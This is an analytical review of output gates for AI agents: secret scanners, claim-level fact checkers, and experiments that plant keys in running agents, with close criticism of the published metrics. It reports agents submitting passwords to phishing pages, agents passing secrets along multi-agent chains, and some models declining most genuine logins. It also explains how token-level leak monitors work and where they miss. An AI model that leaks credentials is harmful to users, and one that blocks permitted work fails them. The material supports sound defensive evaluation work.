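The fault affects about 1 in 64 SendGrid keys, assuming the last character is equally likely to be any of 64 symbols. It never affects JSON Web Tokens signed with HS256, a common type of login token, because their last character cannot be a hyphen. The signature has 256 bits, and each character encodes 6 of them. After 42 characters, 4 bits remain, and the encoding adds two zeros to fill the last character. The last character's value is therefore always a multiple of four, while a hyphen has the value 62.

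Mishra's first repair did not allow a hyphen, letter, digit or underscore right after the key. This fixed all five rules for keys that ended in a hyphen, but the two fixed-length rules no longer detected any keys that were followed by a hyphen. In `pay_live_7Qm2xR9dKw4ZtB8s-backup`, for example, the original kind of rule finds the key because a hyphen follows the final s, but the repaired rule rejects it for the same reason. A second repair, which forbids only a letter, digit or underscore after the key, passed both tests. Neither repair added false alarms on real code.

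### Why the test did not produce a ranking

Mishra applied the same method to Gitleaks and TruffleHog. Gitleaks handled final hyphens correctly but missed six of the nine key types it covers when the key was an argument in a function call. The rules for these six types match a key only at the end of the text or before one of a few characters, such as a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon, so they miss a key before a comma, a closing bracket or the `&` in a web address. The list Mishra quotes has no full stop either, so these rules should also miss a key at the end of a sentence.

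TruffleHog did not have this problem with surrounding text, but it covered the fewest types of key. It also depends on finding related credentials together. It ignored an Amazon access key on its own but found it every time the matching secret key was in the same file. Its overall detection rate was 67% for single keys and 100% when a file contained several credentials. An agent that leaks one key in a short message resembles the single-key case, which is harder to detect.

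Autopilot found all 400 generated keys, Gitleaks found 80% and TruffleHog found 60%. The keys were of ten types, and each scanner found either all 40 keys of a type or none, so the comparison effectively has ten observations rather than 400. None of the differences in recall was statistically significant. The largest was between Autopilot and TruffleHog. Autopilot found four types that TruffleHog missed, and TruffleHog found none that Autopilot missed. If the two were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

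The result also depended on how Mishra made the keys. Gitleaks checks the internal structure of JSON Web Tokens, so it rejected fake tokens that contained only random characters. With realistic tokens, its recall rose to 90%.

False alarms depended even more on the test text. On 700 harmless examples, 200 of them designed to resemble keys, Autopilot raised 17 false alarms and the others raised none. On 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, Autopilot raised the fewest alerts, with 10 compared with 61 from Gitleaks and 68 from TruffleHog. All 10 of Autopilot's alerts were false. But one of the four projects was Autopilot itself, whose code contains many example keys that its scanner is configured to ignore. On the other three projects, Autopilot raised 10 alerts, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27, so much of Autopilot's apparent advantage came from including its own code.

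### Language models and balanced test sets

Better sorting of candidates could remove many of these false alarms. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), Rahman, Wahab and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on labelled strings from SecretBench. Tested on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, it raised 4 false alarms and missed 37 secrets, for an F1 of 0.985. Without fine-tuning, its best F1 was 0.79, even with several examples in the prompt.

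Because half of the test set was secrets, the model looks more precise than it would be in use. If its recall of 97.5% and false-positive rate of 0.27% stayed the same, its precision would be:

| Share of candidate strings that are secrets | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 99.7% |
| 15%, as in the whole of SecretBench | 98.5% |
| 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000 | 42% |

The last figure is also very uncertain because it rests on only four false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.07% to 0.7%, which would put precision anywhere from 73% down to 22%.

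Other features of the test may also raise the model's score. SecretBench's 15,084 secrets include only 4,457 distinct ones, so a random split can put copies of the same key in both the training and test sets. Recall was measured only on secrets that the benchmark's regular expressions had already found. However, some of the 37 misses were disagreements about labels, such as whether a public key counts as a secret.

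Scanners can be much less precise outside the benchmark, as tests on issue reports show. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 54,148 candidate strings, 5,881 of them labelled as secrets. A scanner that reported every candidate would have a precision of about 11%. After training on this collection, CodeBERT, a small language model for code, reached a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 92.9%. When the researchers applied it to 178 popular repositories, its recall was still 87% but its precision fell to 51%. The paper reports an F1 of 81.6% for this second test, which averages the scores for secrets and harmless strings, but F1 for secrets alone was 64%.

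The drop could come from a lower share of secrets, unfamiliar text or both. The labels are also somewhat uncertain because Ahmed and colleagues judged each string from its context. They did not try the keys, for legal and ethical reasons.

Human review is not a reliable substitute for a scanner. In a user study for *IssueGuard*, a browser extension that uses CodeBERT, 50 people had to check issue reports for secrets before submitting them. Without the extension, 66% of them submitted a secret they had overlooked.

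### A test on production web applications

A website can leak keys that were never in its source repository, because the software that builds the site may insert them later. With one organization's permission, Gorijala (2026, *Secrets That Survive Everything*) examined the code that about 2,000 of its web applications sent to visitors' browsers, and found live credentials in 113 of the applications.

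From these applications, Gorijala built GT-194, a benchmark of 194 secrets. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 extracted candidates, and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, agreed with 207 of its 247 labels. Manual review added 27 secrets that Claude had missed. Gorijala then tested nine scanners, of which these five found the most:

| Scanner | Secrets found, of 194 | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
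|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 24 | 86% | 78% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 8 | 90% | 37% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 1,402 | 4% | 32% |
| JSluice | 62 | 89 | 41% | 32% |
| Titus | 40 | 11 | 78% | 21% |

Gorijala built both the winning scanner, SecretSifter, and the benchmark, GT-194. Gorijala's defence of the comparison is that SecretSifter's rules were public before GT-194 existed and that Claude was never given them. But in *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026), a companion paper about the tool, Gorijala acknowledges developing several detection categories with knowledge of the credentials in this organization. These categories include keys for Microsoft's Azure API gateway and encrypted blocks of settings, which make up 91 of the 194 secrets. According to the breakdown by type, SecretSifter found all 91, and the other eight scanners found only four.

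The size of SecretSifter's lead is uncertain because the two papers are inconsistent. *Secrets That Survive Everything* states that four competing scanners, including TruffleHog, received six extra rules for key formats common in the benchmark. The companion paper uses a slightly different benchmark of 198 values and lists the same detection and false-alarm counts as the first paper for all eight competitors, but describes them as results with default settings. The extra rules covered gateway keys and encrypted blocks, yet the four scanners found none of either, so the published counts may come from scanners without those rules. The companion paper also reports that with the extra rules, the best competitors were statistically level with SecretSifter on secrets in plain text.

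The totals for SecretSifter do not agree either. Its detections by type add up to 189, but the paper gives a total of 151. Gorijala attributes the difference to secrets that belong to more than one type, but the numbers of secrets in each type add up to exactly 194.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* reports as its main finding that 27 secrets, or 14%, escaped all nine scanners. Its tables imply that 43 did, or 22%, because SecretSifter missed 43 secrets and no other scanner found any of them. The lower figure leaves out 16 of these that Claude found, although Gorijala does not count Claude as one of the scanners because it helped build the benchmark.

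These problems make the ranking less reliable, but the test still shows how much scanners depend on familiar formats. SecretFinder's 1,402 false alarms came largely from general patterns that match the random-looking file names and identifiers in finished web code. A scanner tuned to one company's systems can do much better there, but it may not do as well elsewhere.

### From source code to agents' messages

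Agents write ordinary sentences as well as code, and sentences give a scanner different clues. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open model that labels secrets and personal data without first collecting candidates, has been tested on both. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) report a recall of 96.5% and a precision of 75% on the code in CredData, counted by token (the small pieces into which the model splits text).

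They also tested the model on short artificial examples. Recall was 71% when a phrase before the secret identified it, as in "my API token is …", 42% when the phrase came after the secret, and 36% when the secret stood alone. Precision was at least 98.7% in all three cases. In code, the variable name usually comes before the value, which may be one reason the model does better there. But an agent can easily put the identifying phrase after the secret, as in "… is the payment key you asked for".

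An agent may also name a key in one place and print it much later. De Bourcy and colleagues tested this kind of separation with personal data. A message might explain that "marigold" means an account number, then give the number after a long stretch of unrelated text. The model missed the number more often when that stretch was longer.

Agents' logs contain many harmless random-looking strings, such as commit identifiers and build numbers. Ahmed and colleagues found the same kinds of string in issue reports and had to filter many of them out before they could label the candidates. Scanners' low precision on issue reports is therefore probably a better guide to their precision on logs than their results on clean code. However, no labelled test here measures how common real secrets are in agents' logs, so we can't use these tests to predict the precision of a gate that reads those logs.

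Mishra's tests of JSON files, web addresses and function calls are directly relevant to agents, because the arguments that an agent passes to its tools often resemble code. The tests do not cover keys that an agent first converts to another encoding, which Mishra names as the most important gap to fill. An agent may also split a key between two arguments of a tool call, so that neither contains a complete match.

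A gate that checks a program's printed output can catch keys that a scanner reading only source files would miss. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studied skills, packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. A skill's files may contain no key, but the skill may print one from the computer's settings when it runs, and the printed text then enters the agent's context.

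Developers can measure missed secrets by adapting Mishra's method to these cases. They would generate fake keys in the right formats and place them in typical agent messages, including at the end of a sentence, inside brackets and in tool arguments. To measure false alarms, they also need a large sample of real messages without secrets, since tests on artificial examples ranked the scanners in the wrong order even for source code.

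## Fact checkers tested on labelled text

A fact checker compares a message with something else, such as a document the agent received, search results, or further answers from the same model. Tests of these checkers use claims about the world or about a supplied document, each labelled in advance by a person or a program.

### From a paragraph to a release decision

Suppose the web shop also has an agent that answers customers. A customer asks about returning a kettle, and the agent drafts this reply:

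"You can return an unused kettle within 30 days of delivery, and return postage is free. We send refunds within five working days. I'm sure you will prefer the newer model."

Under the shop's policy, customers can return unused goods within 30 days of delivery but must pay the postage. The policy does not cover refund times. A typical checker has five steps:

1. It splits the reply into single claims. The first sentence contains two.
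2. It drops whatever it cannot check, here the opinion about the newer model.
3. It fetches the passages relevant to each remaining claim.
4. It decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
5. It turns the verdicts into a release decision.

| Claim | Verdict | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can return an unused kettle within 30 days of delivery | supported | keep |
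| Return postage is free | contradicted | remove |
| The shop sends refunds within five working days | left open | remove, or ask a person |

How to handle the refund claim is a policy decision. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classifies claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and accepts only the supported ones.

Splitting can introduce errors. A careless splitter might turn the first claim into "you can return the kettle within 30 days" and "the kettle is unused". The policy supports the original sentence but neither of these parts. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that after a wrong split, even correct verdicts on all the parts can give the wrong verdict on the whole. Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers often accepted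 a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it. Splitting too finely can inflate the share of claims that pass by adding trivial ones such as "there is a kettle", according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025).

For the fourth step, many checkers use a small model trained to judge entailment, meaning whether a text establishes a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a model with 770 million parameters could match GPT-4 at this for 1/400 of the cost. It also combined earlier tests into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. Simpler programs that match numbers or phrases can fail on formatting. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) checked 50 samples and found that six of one detector's seven false alarms involved figures that a model had copied correctly but written as "$X million".

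### Unsupported claims and false claims

The free postage claim is false, while the refund claim is unsupported and may be true. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested how well language models detect each kind of fault. A language model wrote 849 accurate one-line descriptions of 85 decisions by New York's highest court, in the style lawyers use after a citation. A model then altered them, either to contradict the decision (such as by changing "affirmed" to "reversed") or to add something the decision does not mention, such as a precedent it never cites. The decisions contradicted half of the resulting 3,396 claims, did not address a quarter and supported a quarter, so 75% of the claims were faulty.

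Seven models labelled each claim with the full decision in the prompt. These are the results for four of them and the average for all seven:

| Model | Contradicted claims passed as supported | Unaddressed claims passed as supported | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% | 11% |
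| All seven | 4.3% | 15.4% | 2.2% |

A gate with the average error rates would have a recall of 92% on this mixture, but only 85% if every fault were an unaddressed claim. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because the researchers also used it to extract the real examples on which they modelled the generated claims.

Some of the hardest claims were true but not stated in the source. One described a case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The court's decision gives only the number of the section of traffic law that covers this offence. Models often passed the claim because they relied on outside knowledge of the law, although the test required them to use only the decision. Passing such a claim is harmless if the gate only needs to stop false statements, but it is an error if the company must be able to trace every statement to its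 source.

A claim can also be false even when the source it is checked against supports it. If the gate checks the kettle reply against last year's policy, which offered free postage, it will pass the false claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to checking research reports only against the sources they cite, because those sources may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen.

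### The right source but the wrong page

Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder than finding one on the right topic. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) corrupted about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs in several ways. Each model saw the legal passage and the cited text, usually just the cited page, and had to answer whether the citation supported the point. The corruption was easiest to detect when the cited case was replaced with an unrelated one, and hardest when the case stayed the same but the page number changed.

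Verma tested fourteen model configurations, all of which newer models have since replaced. The table shows results for court opinions, and its last column is calculated from them:

| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged | Precision if 5% of citations have the wrong page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 21% |
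| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 8% |

When models missed a citation to the wrong page, it was usually because the page covered the right subject. Prompting them to check that the cited page supported the claim raised recall for wrong pages by 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions, but also raised the false-positive rate.

Some of these misses may be errors in the labels. Verma's program labelled every citation with a changed page as unsupported, but a nearby page can continue the same argument. Three legal analysts who labelled 23 citations from each collection agreed with the program 88% of the time on opinions and 84% on briefs.

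### Missing and outdated evidence

A gate that has to find its own evidence may treat a failed search as proof that a claim is false. Kim and colleagues observed this when testing checkers for invented references. Letting GPT-5.1 run up to five database searches per reference raised its recall from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 41% to 48%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, searching more than tripled the false-positive rate. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database covers only part of the literature. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the databases or its details conflict with a record, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

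A model's own knowledge also goes out of date. Without searches, GPT-5.1 treated unfamiliar papers as invented. It wrongly flagged 76% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% in the main test, whose papers were mostly from 2021 to 2023.

A checker that relies on a hosted model can also change without notice. Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate on the same test was 7% in May 2026 and 15% in September. Rewording the prompt alone moved models' false-positive rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. An operator would therefore have to repeat the test regularly with the gate's exact prompt.

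### Disagreement about the labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked the labels on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. These included the collections in LLM-AggreFact, such as RAGTruth, which consists of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. Half of the examples were labelled as supported. Four language models checked every example, and people then reviewed 344 cases in which a model had disagreed with the label and given reasons that looked sound. They judged 117 examples (6.7% of the total) mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) ambiguous. These are minimum figures, because nobody reviewed wrong labels that all four models had accepted.

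In one ambiguous example, a football report used "United" and the claim used "Red Devils". Both can mean Manchester United, but a labeller who does not know this would find no support for the claim. The reviewers at first agreed in only 52% of cases. Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck from second to fifth place among nine checkers, so small differences between checkers on such benchmarks mean little.

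The benchmark was also easier than a gate's real work in one respect. Seo and colleagues had discarded about 42% of the original examples because a model judged the statement ambiguous or unverifiable when read alone. In "This is not considered overpopulation", for example, it is unclear what "this" refers to. A gate may be able to work out the meaning from the rest of the message, but it must either pass or withhold every claim, including the difficult ones.

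Experts also make many mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects, and included hidden test claims with known answers. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four fifths of the hidden claims were unsupported, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of the unsupported ones, even if they got every supported claim wrong. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI checkers that disagreed with the existing labels. This suggests that people are better at settling a specific dispute than at checking a long report without help.

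People sometimes disagree about the labelling rule itself. Kim and colleagues found that the top-ranked checker changed depending on whether a reference counted as invented when it cited a real paper but named the wrong conference.

### Agreement between repeated answers

If no document is available, a gate can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that is guessing will often give different answers. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares each sentence with other sampled responses. Semantic entropy, also from 2023, first groups answers that have the same meaning, so that "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" count as one. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the formula:

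SE = −Σ p(Cᵢ) log p(Cᵢ)

Here p(Cᵢ) is the total probability of the answers in group i. Suppose a customer asks how long the kettle's guarantee lasts. Of ten answers, six are "two years", three are "one year" and one is "five years". If we treat these shares as probabilities and use base-2 logarithms, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. A gate with a threshold of 1 bit would flag the answer.

If all ten answers are "two years", they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. This is the lowest possible score, and it is the same whether the guarantee really lasts two years or one. Any threshold low enough to catch such an error would also flag every correct answer that the model gives consistently. More samples help only if the model sometimes answers differently. If it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 15 samples will all contain that answer in about 46% of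 cases.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. For four models, semantic entropy ranked a random inconsistent error as more suspicious than a random correct answer 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, where 50% is chance. The figure can fall below 50% because self-consistent errors always receive the lowest score, while some correct answers score higher because the model's samples vary in wording and meaning.

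Larger models in the study made fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Using a different model as the checker can help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of the model that gave the answer, then added a second detector that used another model's activity. Adding the second detector raised the ranking score from 69–79% to 79–88% on self-consistent errors from a question set not used in training.

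### Translating a policy into logic

A company with a written policy can instead translate it into logical rules and have a program apply them. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the service that AWS sells for this purpose. A language model translates the policy into a set of rules M, which experts can correct. For each customer question and answer, three language models then produce premises P and a conclusion C. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical formulas, returns one of these main verdicts:

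- Valid: C follows from M and P.
- Invalid: the opposite of C follows from M and P.
- Satisfiable: neither follows, so the answer depends on something that nobody stated.

The service returns other verdicts if the premises contradict the rules, the text does not fit the rules' vocabulary, or the three translations disagree.

In the paper's example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly answers "no". Low-season admission is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off and pay a $10 processing fee, which brings the price to $32.50, or $35.75 with 10% tax, which is over budget. But visitors can also buy credits worth a dollar each for 60 cents, although using them limits the discount to 25%. The price before tax is then $38.125. The visitor can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or about $35.34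 with tax, which is just within budget. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", while two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer.

The solver applies the rules exactly, but the translation of text into logic can be wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) tests a translation by turning the formula back into ordinary language, translating that into logic again and checking whether the two formulas are equivalent. This check can miss an error if the model misreads a phrase the same way both times.

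AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. The closest figure in An and colleagues' test measures something different. They ran 377 correct and 186 faulty answers through the service three times, for 1,689 decisions. It approved 169 correct answers and 10 faulty ones. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals:

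1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, and one that approved everything would score 67%. The service's plain accuracy was 42.4%. Used as a gate that releases only approved answers, it would withhold 98% of the faulty answers (its recall) and 85.1% of the correct ones (its false-positive rate). Only 36% of the answers it withheld were faulty, barely more than the 33% in the whole test set.

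An and colleagues argue that a withheld answer can be recovered, because a model can revise it using the solver's explanation or a person can take over. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service approved from 9% to 46%. Correcting the rules by hand also helped. With the corrected rules for an airline's refund policy, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers and none of 18 faulty ones. Even if those 18 were a random sample, the service could still approve as many as 15% of faulty answers.

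### What a stricter threshold withholds

An and colleagues also ran other checkers on the same answers. The table applies their error rates to 1,000 answers, of which 50 are faulty:

| Checker | Faulty answers released, of 50 | Correct answers withheld, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50 | 0 |
| MiniCheck | 17 | 149 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 11 | 130 |
| Language model with extended reasoning | 4 | 428 |
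| AWS service, one translation | 2 | 684 |
| AWS service, three matching translations | 1 | 808 |

SelfCheckGPT withholds about three correct answers for each faulty one it stops. Replacing it with the strictest AWS setting stops about 10 more faulty answers but withholds 678 more correct ones, or about 70 for each extra faulty answer stopped. The switch is worthwhile only if releasing a faulty answer does at least 70 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. A false promise of a loan at 0% interest might do that much harm, but a wrong remark about a kettle's colour would not.

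The test probably overstates SelfCheckGPT's accuracy. The researchers made most of the faulty answers by altering correct ones, so a model's own repeated answers would often disagree with them. In real use, the model would have produced the faulty answer itself and might repeat it every time.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) introduced conformal filtering, which lets developers derive the threshold for single claims from a target error rate. A scorer rates how likely each claim is to be true, and the gate removes claims that score at or below the threshold. To set the threshold, developers label the claims in n answers and find, for each answer, the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. If they accept a failure rate of α, they use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest of these thresholds. If new answers resemble the labelled ones, at least a fraction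 1 − α of them will contain no false claims after filtering.

With 19 labelled answers and a target failure rate of 10%, developers use the 18th smallest threshold. At 5% they use the highest, so the most convincing false claim determines how strict the gate is. If that claim scored 0.92, the gate would remove the true statement about the 30-day return period unless that statement scored higher. At 1% they would need a 20th threshold, which doesn't exist, so the gate has to remove everything. A 1% target needs at least 99 labelled answers, and no number is enough for a target of zero.

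*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. At strict targets, the filters removed most true claims and often returned an empty answer, which the usual measure counts as factual. The guarantee also failed when the labelled answers came from a different model, or when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled answers brought the filter back to its target, but it then returned far more empty answers.

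## Experiments that plant secrets in running agents

In tests on labelled text, someone has to judge whether each string is a real secret, and some of those judgements are wrong. Researchers can avoid this by planting the secret themselves. For example, a tester might put a new random key in the web shop's settings file, ask an agent to repair the login page, and search everything the agent sends for that key. A long random string will not appear by chance, so any match sent to someone who should not have the key is a leak.

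Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) planted markers among personal data in simulated company records. On 1,000 test passages, a search for the markers had 100% precision but only 8% recall, because agents usually paraphrased the data. They might write that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnosis code. Searching for exact copies works better for keys, because a paraphrased key is useless, but it still misses copies the agent has altered.

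Companies can use the same idea outside the laboratory by planting honeytokens, which are fake credentials whose appearance in an output proves a leak. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces honeytokens to work by Spitzner and to the "honeywords" of Juels and Rivest, which are fake passwords stored alongside the real one. A thief who steals and cracks the password file cannot tell which password is real, and trying a fake one sets off an alarm.

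### Leaks to the wrong recipient

An agent that logs in to a website has to send a password, so a password in its output is not always a leak. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models fake passwords and personal records for 15 invented services. In one test, a user asked the agent to log in at a given address. In another, the agent sorted an inbox and nobody asked it to log in. Half the links led to genuine pages and half to phishing pages, which imitate a service to collect passwords. The test software recorded every submitted form and compared the values with the planted ones, so the scores did not depend on what the agents said they had done.

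| Model | Leaked when asked to log in | Genuine logins not attempted | Leaked when sorting an inbox | Genuine logins not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

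The lower leak rates in the inbox test are partly due to inaction. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of phishing cases, but it submitted nothing in 88.3% of genuine cases.

When models did check the address, they usually looked only at the site's name. Asked to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 9.4% of cases when the name was misspelled, but in 90.6% when the name was right and the connection was unencrypted. Giving GPT-5-mini the official addresses and telling it to compare them cut its leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4% and raised the share of genuine logins it attempted by 23 percentage points. A gate that searches outgoing text for passwords would flag both genuine and phishing logins, so it also needs a list of approved destinations.

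### How a key spreads between agents

An agent can also leak a key that it never needed. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) connected four agents in a chain: a planner, a researcher, a coder and an executor, each running on a different small open model. Each agent added its output to a shared context that all later agents read. The agents could search a simulated company repository containing 40 secrets. If the researcher opened a settings file to diagnose a fault, any key in that file could enter the shared context and reappear in the coder's program or the executor's final answer.

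Tapwal and colleagues ran 2,000 tasks, and without a defence the agents leaked at least one secret in 71.2% of them. The rate was 70.4% when requests put little pressure on the agents to reveal credentials and 73.5% when they put the most. The researchers conclude that sharing a context is enough to cause leaks. However, they built all the tasks around 13 categories of attack, so 71.2% is not an estimate of the leak rate in ordinary office work.

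They describe how the risk grows along the chain with this formula, where pⱼ is the chance that agent j repeats the secret:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If three later agents each have a 10% chance of repeating the key, the chance that none of them does is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 27%.

The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Tapwal and colleagues call this assumption conservative, because a key that one agent repeats becomes more likely to reappear later. But repeating a key that has already leaked does not raise the chance of at least one leak. If three agents each fail in 10% of runs, that chance ranges from 10%, when they all fail in the same runs, to 30%, when their failures never coincide. Adding agents can never lower the chance in this model.

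### Stopping a key while the model writes it

By the time a gate reads a finished message, another agent may already have received the key. Tapwal and colleagues' defence, also called PRISM, checks each token as the model produces it. It calculates a risk score between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·f + b))

Here f is a list of 16 measurements, w contains their weights and b is a constant. Some measurements describe the text, such as whether it matches a credential format. Others describe the model's probabilities for the next token, or whether the agent has just used a tool. The researchers fitted the weights on runs with a simulated healthcare repository, then tested them on a payments repository with different secrets.

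With every measurement at its training average, the constant of −2.195 gives a score of about 0.10. The three largest weights are 0.883 for a credential-like pattern, 0.778 for probability concentrated on a few tokens, and 0.554 for low entropy. If all three measurements are one standard deviation above average in the risky direction, the sum is −2.195 + 0.883 + 0.778 + 0.554 = 0.02, and the score is about 0.50. The score determines what happens to the token:

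- Green, below 0.30: the token passes.
- Yellow, from 0.30 to below 0.60: a placeholder replaces the token.
- Red, 0.60 or above: the model stops writing.

Entropy here measures the model's uncertainty about its next token, whereas secret scanners measure the entropy of characters in a finished string. Before the agent mentions the web shop's key, it could continue its sentence in many ways. Once it has written `pay_live_7Qm2`, an accurate copy can continue in only one way, so the model puts most of its probability on that continuation and the entropy falls. A monitor may therefore be able to stop the model before it finishes the key.

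Tapwal and colleagues prove an upper limit on this entropy. If a model with a vocabulary of V tokens gives the correct next token a probability of at least q, its entropy is at most:

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) + (1 − q) log(V − 1)

For q = 0.9 and V = 32,000, this is about 13% of the maximum entropy (the paper gives 15%). Low entropy does not show that a model is copying a key, though, because entropy also falls when the model copies a file name or finishes a common phrase.

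Entropy alone appears to be a weak signal. In the training runs, average entropy was 9.4% of the maximum for outputs with leaks and 18.3% for clean ones, but the standard deviation was 14 percentage points in both groups, so they overlapped heavily. The warning can also come after copying has begun. In the paper's example, the model copied a key from about the 16th to the 30th token, and entropy crossed the lower-confidence limit (for q = 0.8) only at about the 20th.

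When PRISM used only signals from the text, 1.4% of tasks leaked, compared with at least 5.3% for a version that relied mainly on the model's probabilities. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. 72% of first red alarms came from the planner, before any agent had retrieved a key, so PRISM seems to have been reacting to suspicious requests in those cases.

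### How recall can be 71% with no leaks

Tapwal and colleagues report a precision of 1.000, a recall of 0.712 and no observed leaks. Under the usual definition, a recall of 0.712 would mean that PRISM missed 29% of the leaks. But 0.712 is also exactly the share of tasks that leaked without a defence, and the other results suggest why:

| Defence | Tasks still leaking | Reported recall | 71.2% minus tasks still leaking | Share of the original leaks prevented |
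|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.0% | 0.712 | 71.2% | 100% |
| Model trained to mark secrets | 15.0% | 0.562 | 56.2% | 79% |
| Classifier using text features | 19.2% | 0.520 | 52.0% | 73% |
| detect-secrets scanner | 43.3% | 0.279 | 27.9% | 39% |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 0.070 | 7.0% | 10% |

For eight of the nine defences, the reported recall equals the fall in the leak rate. Recall therefore appears to be the share of all 2,000 tasks in which the defence prevented a leak. Only 1,424 of those tasks leaked without a defence, so even a perfect defence could not score above 0.712. Among those 1,424 tasks, PRISM's recall would be 100%.

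The paper gives two other explanations, and neither fits well. One is that the token monitor caught 71.2% of the leaking tasks and a backup check caught the rest. But the paper also reports that the backup check caught nothing extra and that removing it left the leak rate at zero. The other is that recall counts suspicious passages instead of tasks, but then its match with the leak rate would be a coincidence for eight separate defences.

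The perfect precision is harder to accept. In the paper's breakdown of risk scores, 30.8% of the clean tasks scored between 0.65 and 0.75, which is in the red zone, where PRISM is supposed to stop the model. That would be about 177 false alarms among 1,359 red results, for a precision of at most 87%. The paper itself reports 86% precision on a separate set of 200 tasks.

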